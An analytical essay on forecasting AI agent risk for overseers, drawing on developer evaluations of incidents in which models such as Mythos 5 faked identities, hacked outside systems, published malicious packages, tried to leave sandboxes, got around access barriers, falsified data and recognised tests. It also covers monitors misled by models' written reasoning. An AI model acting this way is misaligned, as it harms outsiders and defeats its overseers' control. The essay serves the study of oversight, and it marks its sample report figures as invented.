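Anthropic built a simulated version of this kind of situation to measure how its models behave in it. An automated auditor, also an AI system, set up capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, along with a realistic imitation of the internet. The event being measured was the agent taking at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second set of scenarios used ordinary coding work that the agent couldn't finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

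| Model | Severely harmful action in the security task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic reports 150 runs in the security task without specifying whether that means 150 for each model, but it almost certainly does. If Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had each had 50 runs, no whole number of runs would come to 31% or 33%. With 150 runs per model, the margins of error are about six to eight percentage points. Mythos 5 is then clearly worse than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which can't be distinguished from each other. Neither of those two improves on the older Opus 4.7.

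The models rank differently in the second column. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, although it took a severely harmful action in a third of the security runs. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of escape attempts, although Anthropic wrote in the caption that Mythos 5 did. A conditional rate from one situation therefore poorly predicts the rate in another, even when both involve an impossible task and a boundary.

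To forecast real use from the 82%, an overseer would need to multiply it by an exposure rate, but Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in deployment. It also expects the 82% to be too high for a fixed environment, because the auditor looks for ways to make the model misbehave.

The simulation causes a further problem. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people it met for bots or actors. The model was right that the environment was simulated, so some of these runs may not show what it would do on the real internet. For a forecast, the rate has to be split again:

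$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{concludes it is fake}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{concludes it is fake})$$

This holds for the replication because no model did severe harm while stating that everything was real. Both factors were lower for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5. The first factor could be much lower in real use, where the evidence suggests that the environment is real, but the incidents show that it isn't zero. Anthropic replayed the part of the internal research model's run in which it debated whether the internet was real, and in 75% of the replays the model wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated.

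### Restarting the recorded runs

A single bad run could be an unlucky draw from an agent that usually behaves well. Anthropic checked this by restarting models for one turn from points just before the harmful actions in three of the incidents. The table shows how often the restarted model did not go ahead, with values read from a chart and therefore approximate:

| Restarted model | From Mythos 5's run | From the internal model's run | From Opus 4.7's run |
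|---|---|---|---|
| The model that produced the run | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

The first row suggests that bad luck at these points doesn't explain the incidents, since each model usually made the same choice again. In the row for Opus 5, the results depend heavily on the starting point. The model always held back when it continued Mythos 5's run but almost never did when it continued the internal model's run, so a tester who used only one of those runs would misjudge it. Anthropic cautions that the newer models continued a history written by another model, and for only one turn.

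Luck played a larger part in the one case where an agent stopped on its own. Late in its run, the internal model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns.

The 5.5% applies to a window of up to ten actions, so the chance of stopping in a longer run depends on how successive windows are linked. If they are independent, the chance that the agent has stopped after *k* windows is 1 − 0.945ᵏ. If the agent in effect decides once and keeps to its decision, the chance stays at 5.5%. Anthropic doesn't know which description is closer to the truth. The middle row below shows a partial link, using the beta-binomial model:

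| Link between windows | Stopped within 10 actions | Within 100 actions | Within 500 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.5% | 43% | 94% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 | 5.5% | 21% | 35% |
| One decision for the whole run | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

With independent windows, half of the runs would stop within about 120 actions. An overseer could expect the agent to stop eventually but couldn't predict when, and the agent could do a lot of damage before then. With a single decision, about 19 runs in 20 would continue until something else ended them. The difference matters for agents like these because the internal model's run had more than 1,300 actions and Opus 4.7's had more than 2,000.

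Even if the windows are independent, the 5.5% probably doesn't apply to the whole run. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one or made other details look fake, the model never stopped, so its chance of stopping depended on evidence it saw only late in the run. By then, about 470 actions had passed since it first turned to systems outside the exercise. With an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, only about 7% of runs would have lasted that long.

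A tester could learn more about the link between successive decisions by continuing the restarts that didn't stop. If about 5.5% of the remaining runs stopped in each new window while the evidence stayed the same, the decisions would be close to independent. If hardly any stopped, the first decision would largely determine the later ones. The result would still depend on the quality of the simulation, because a Claude model wrote the tool responses in the longer restarts. The agent's earlier harmful actions also remained in its history, and Anthropic notes that some of the misbehaviour may just be a continuation of them.

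### Editing what the agent sees

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation. If it was acting on that belief, stronger evidence of a real connection should have changed its actions. Anthropic restarted the model from two points in the transcript, edited to include signs of either a real or a simulated connection, and let it continue for five turns. At the second point, the model was about to commit to publishing a malicious software package. With signs of a real connection, it mentioned that the target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of restarts, the same share as before.

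The model changed its actions only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic added a line to a tool's output saying that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never continued with its original way of publishing the package, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A tester who tried only the weaker signs would have concluded that realism does not affect this agent's actions.

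Reminders about the rules worked, but their effect faded quickly. Anthropic inserted a user message that limited the agent to the systems named in its task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of restarts when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 55% after one more turn of its own activity, 45% after two and 40% after three. It never stopped without a reminder. A Markov chain with a single state for "the agent has received a reminder" would merge these different rates into one.

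Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. When Anthropic asked whether its target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time, but it also claimed to have permission to access the system 75% of the time. Further proof that the company was real therefore told it nothing new, whereas information about permission did:

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to alter data, get past a login or scan the system | Any engagement |
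|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The notice cut overall engagement by two-thirds and the more serious kind by nine-tenths, so its measured effect depends on how the forecaster defines the event. All the percentages are consistent with 48 restarts per row. If that number is right and the restarts are independent, the 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

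The internal model's behavior changed most when Anthropic revised its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty. With those instructions, it gave up within four turns in every restart from the point where it found that its target was offline. In restarts from a later point, after it had begun reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

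Language models graded most of these results, and Anthropic's researchers could not check every output by hand. The researchers trust comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions. The fall from 69% to 23% is therefore stronger evidence than either figure alone.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the tests. The agents had been told that they had no internet access, so they may have had good reason to think that what they found was part of the exercise. Anthropic also found it encouraging that its most recent model had stopped once it recognised a real target.

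By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment calls the models' behaviour misaligned and concedes that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

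The experiments weakened both of the July arguments. The 5.5% result suggests that the encouraging stop was mostly luck. In the edited transcripts, Mythos 5's actions changed little when it acknowledged that the target might be real, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain what it did. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly identified new evidence as real in its reasoning after only about 1% of its actions.

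Written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One monitor that reviewed transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed it only messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. A forecaster who counted incidents with a monitor that reads the reasoning could seriously underestimate the conditional rate. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than restarts, saying that researchers have more experience with the first two. That is hard to reconcile with its own results, since restarts helped correct a diagnosis that had relied on the written reasoning.

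The July and September diagnoses concern different factors in the same product, the exposure rate and the conditional rate. Closing the connection would have reduced the exposure rate to zero, and Anthropic believes this would have prevented the incidents, but it would not have changed the conditional rate. That rate matters when a connection is open on purpose and there is no misconfiguration to fix, as in AISI's test, where Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in about a fifth of the runs.

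Anthropic found no single cause for the models' biased reasoning, but it found a change in training that reduces it. Before releasing Mythos 5, it trained two versions. One practised on tasks that taught it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic released the other, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers omitting those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, while the released model averaged 4.1. The experiment used only 12 scenarios and, again, a model as grader.

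There have been few independent checks so far. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but METR had not published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different document for METR, Anthropic's August risk report. They worked only from that report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

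AISI investigated its own incident separately. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the original test and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

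XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute between the two organisations over whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. If training explains the improvement, the lower conditional rates should largely carry over to real use. But if the models are recognising tests, the 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1 could be too low, even though the auditor tends to push them up. Anthropic found that these models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation. This supports the training explanation, but only if the models write it down when they recognise a test.

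## What overseers need to know about each source

An overseer who has to approve, limit or stop a deployment usually sees the test results but not the tests. The overseer needs a different figure for each source of uncertainty, and each source has different remedies.

| Source | Question to ask | Number to request | How risk grows with use | What reduces it | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
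| Agent randomness | Once a situation arises, how often does the agent misbehave? | Conditional rate, from several restarts in each of many situations | In step with the number of times the situation arises, if the agent decides afresh each time | Retraining, clearer instructions, a required confirmation | A temperature of 0, or a better tool, which only makes the situation rarer |
| Environment randomness | How often will the situation arise, and how many runs will it affect at once? | Exposure rate from recent logs, and the number of runs that share a fault | Steadily if faults affect single runs, in bursts if they affect whole sites | Better tools, fewer permissions, limits on where the agent works | Retraining, which leaves the situation as common as before |
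| Model error | How different could real use be from the tests? | A range that includes past forecast errors, and a list of known differences | The same mistake applies to every run, so a larger deployment multiplies it | New kinds of test, checks against real use | More runs of the same test |

A safety margin or a smaller release limits the damage from model error, though it doesn't reduce the error itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one way to restrict a release. The two products are the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic restricts access to prevent misuse, but an overseer could also restrict access to an agent because the forecast of its behaviour is uncertain.

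### When the split matters

A customer who wants the agent to book one flight needs to know only the total probability of an unapproved purchase. That probability is also enough for a large batch of bookings if the losses simply add up. An airline that expects six unapproved purchases in 10,000 bookings, at $200 each, expects to lose $1,200 whatever causes them.

With repeated use, the overseer also has to decide how to react to early incidents. Suppose the forecast is 0.06% per booking, and the agent makes one unapproved purchase in its first 100 bookings. If the forecaster has measured the 0.06% well, this is probably bad luck. But if the overseer had thought there was a 10% chance that the true rate was 1%, that chance should now rise to about 42%, which may justify a pause. If many copies of the agent are running, the overseer also needs to know whether to prepare for a few scattered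 refunds or a burst at one site.

Overseers also can't apply the total to a changed environment. If corrupted fares occur in 0.2% of runs and the agent buys in 30% of those runs, the expected number of purchases in 10,000 runs is 6. If the agent moves to a market where corrupted fares occur in 2% of runs, the expected number rises to 60.

Choosing between remedies requires knowing what each would change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives rates of unauthorised transactions in simulated workplaces. OpenAI tested four models with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The results for two of them were:

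| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Adding the policy to the older model helped almost as much as switching to the newer one. With the newer model, the policy prevented only about a third of the remaining cases, and it didn't reduce data leaks (4.3% without it, 4.5% with it). OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates are a poor guide to how many unauthorised transactions to expect in use.

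After an accident, an overseer can divide the blame by asking who controlled each rate and what they knew. The shares of variance don't help with this, because they depend on the order of events. A data supplier and a developer can both be at fault for the same purchase, the supplier for the exposure rate if it hid frequent faults, and the developer for the conditional rate if it released the agent knowing it bought after 30% of faults.

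### Does the split give false precision?

Separate figures for agent and environment randomness may look more exact than they are. Each may come from only a few events, and both depend on where the forecaster draws the line between agent and environment. The published intervals usually cover only sampling error. Anthropic notes that simple binomial intervals on coding benchmarks span one or two percentage points, and that differences in computing resources add to that. It advises scepticism about score differences of less than three points until the test set-ups are documented and matched.

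A single figure has these problems too. A 0.06% forecast based on two faults and six purchases is just as uncertain as the two rates used to calculate it, and overseers can't tell from it which remedy would work.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) shows the same problem inside an agent. An agent may report low confidence because the task is hard, which calls for caution, or because the request is vague, which calls for a question. Matsnev had agents report the two separately and ask for clarification when the request seemed too vague. On household tasks, this raised their F1 score by an average of 73% over reporting a single confidence figure. F1 is high when an agent asks about most vague requests and few clear ones. Half of the tasks were deliberately vague, so the gain in ordinary use could be quite different. Still, the result suggests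 even rough separate figures can improve a decision.

The objection is a good reason to round the figures and to write "unknown" where nobody has measured a rate. "About 30% after a fault, frequency of faults unknown" is an incomplete forecast, but an overseer who reads it knows to measure how often faults occur next.

### What another test is worth

A test has value for a decision only if some possible result would change it. If *d* is the decision, *r* the test result and *U* the payoff, the value of a test before subtracting its cost is

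$$E_r\Big[\max_d E(U \mid d, r)\Big] - \max_d E(U \mid d)$$

The first term is the average payoff from choosing after seeing the result, and the second is the payoff from choosing now.

Suppose an airline would save $8,000 by using the agent for 10,000 bookings, and each unapproved purchase costs $1,000. It expects 20 corrupted fares. The overseer thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent buys after 10% of them and a 30% chance that it buys after 80%:

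| Decision | If the conditional rate is 10% | If it is 80% | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $8,000 − $2,000 = $6,000 | $8,000 − $16,000 = −$8,000 | $1,800 |
| Hold | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without more information, the overseer should release the agent, for an average payoff of $1,800. An overseer who knew the true conditional rate would release it only if the rate were 10%, for an average payoff of 0.7 × $6,000 = $4,200. Perfect information is therefore worth $2,400, and no test of the conditional rate can be worth more.

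A single test run with a corrupted fare provides most of that value. The overseer should hold the release if the agent buys and go ahead with it if the agent asks. The average payoff is then 0.7 × 0.9 × $6,000 − 0.3 × 0.2 × $8,000 = $3,300, so the run is worth $1,500. Five such runs are worth about $2,200. An ordinary test run has a 0.2% chance of containing a corrupted fare, so it is worth about $3.

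The test would be worth nothing if the airline would save $20,000 instead of $8,000, because release would pay off at either rate. It would also be worth nothing if the agent recognised the test and always asked first, because the result would be the same at both rates. An overseer who didn't know the agent had recognised the test would be reassured by the clean result.

### Two tempting mistakes

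A predictable agent can do more harm than an erratic one. An agent that makes an unapproved purchase after every corrupted fare shows no randomness once the fault has occurred, but it makes 20 such purchases if there are 20 faults. An erratic agent that buys 30% of the time makes about six. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with the user's intent. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

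The predictable agent is the more dangerous of the two until someone finds the trigger, but its harm is easier to prevent. One test with a corrupted fare reveals the problem, and a rule that blocks purchases at suspicious fares could stop all 20.

A rare fault does not by itself excuse what an agent does next, though Anthropic partly excused its agents this way in its first diagnosis of the 2026 incidents. Overseers can check whether the agent matters by putting another agent in the same situation. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Since both faced the same kinds of barrier, the difference comes from the agents. Even a rare fault will happen many times in a large deployment. If a fault corrupted the fare in 0.2% of runs, it would affect 20,000 of ten million bookings.

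Blaming the environment is sometimes fair. If a corrupted fare looks exactly like the one the customer approved, even a careful human would buy the ticket. Any agent would then have a high rate of mistaken purchases when the fare is corrupted, and the remedy is to fix the price feed.

### What developers report now

The GPT-6 Astra card contains many conditional rates, often with the test conditions. For the test with barriers, OpenAI says that the agents used maximum reasoning effort and had no system-level safeguards. It also warns that several of its tests don't reflect rates in real use. But it doesn't estimate how often users' agents will run into such barriers, so an overseer can't turn the 19% into a forecast.

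The stated conditions may also differ from the overseer's. OpenAI ran its safety tests for the August update to GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings, to match most use. An overseer should ask for rates at the setting the deployment will use.

OpenAI's simulated deployment comes closest to including exposure, because it replays real tasks from its own employees' coding work. Common situations therefore appear more often than rare ones, as they do in that work. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact binomial interval for Astra is 0.04% to 0.09%, but several kinds of model error fall outside it:

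- OpenAI considers the results a poor direct measure of risk for outside customers, whose tasks differ.
- Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.
- The monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be a fall in detection.

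Each model also answered each task only once, so the flags don't show whether a few tasks always trigger misbehaviour or many tasks each carry a small risk of it.

Other parts of the card do use repeated runs. The security company Gray Swan tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. These estimates give an overseer some idea of how the risk grows with use. OpenAI also reports 95% intervals for one set of tests, in which attackers try to get harmful answers.

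The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated security tasks where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions beyond the task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The card gives both counts, so readers can calculate 95% confidence intervals of 9% to 15% and 0.05% to 1.4%. These don't overlap, so the clearer instructions almost certainly reduced malicious actions in the simulation.

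Results from Apollo Research, another outside tester, show why even a large test may not establish how often an agent misbehaves. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, and in none of 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that false data would do. The second result alone would put an upper limit of 0.015% on the rate of falsification under those instructions. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

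The problem may be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the next model's card, which reports similar results on most alignment tests but more signs that the model recognises tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is reasonable to widen the margin for model error when recognition increases and scores stay the same.

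The rules leave developers a lot of freedom. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to rigorous and reproducible evaluations. The code lists adequate sample sizes, statistical significance, disclosed test conditions and repeated runs as signs of rigour, but it allows companies to express the resulting risk in words. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but it doesn't prescribe repeated runs, intervals or exposure estimates. Both concern very serious harms, so neither would require an airline to report its agent's unapproved purchases.

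### A model report

A one-page report on the booking agent could look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to let the agent buy tickets at 20 sites, with 500 bookings at each |
| Event | A purchase that the customer did not accept, as judged by a person reading the log |
| Agent | One model version at temperature 1, with its current software |
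| Environment | Search tool, price feed, web page, stored memory and customers |
| Main situation | The price feed sends a corrupted fare |
| Exposure rate | 0.20% (20 of 10,000 feeds checked last month, one per site, across the supplier's customers; 95% interval 0.12% to 0.31%) |
| Conditional rate | 30% (60 of 200 runs, with ten restarts from each of 20 faults; 95% interval 18% to 42%, allowing for differences between faults) |
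| Runs without the fault | No unapproved purchases in 30,000 tests, so these runs could add up to one per 10,000 bookings |
| Forecast from the main situation | 6 purchases expected in 10,000 bookings, with a range of 3 to 11 for the expected number |
| If each fault affects one run | More than a 99% chance of at least one purchase, and probably 1 to 14 in total |
| If each fault affects a whole site | About a 4% chance of any purchases, with about 150 at an affected site |
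| Known gaps | Simulated customers were politer than real ones; the agent mentioned a test in 8% of runs; earlier forecasts were too low by up to a factor of 3 |
| Upper figure with a margin | 33 expected purchases (11 × 3) |
| Remedy for the environment | A fare check would cut the exposure rate to 0.05%, leaving 1.5 expected purchases |
| Remedy for the agent | Retraining would cut the conditional rate to 10%, leaving 2 expected purchases |
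| Recommendation | Add the fare check, start with two sites, and stop the agent at any site after three unapproved purchases |
| Valid until | The model, its software or the price feed changes, or three months pass |
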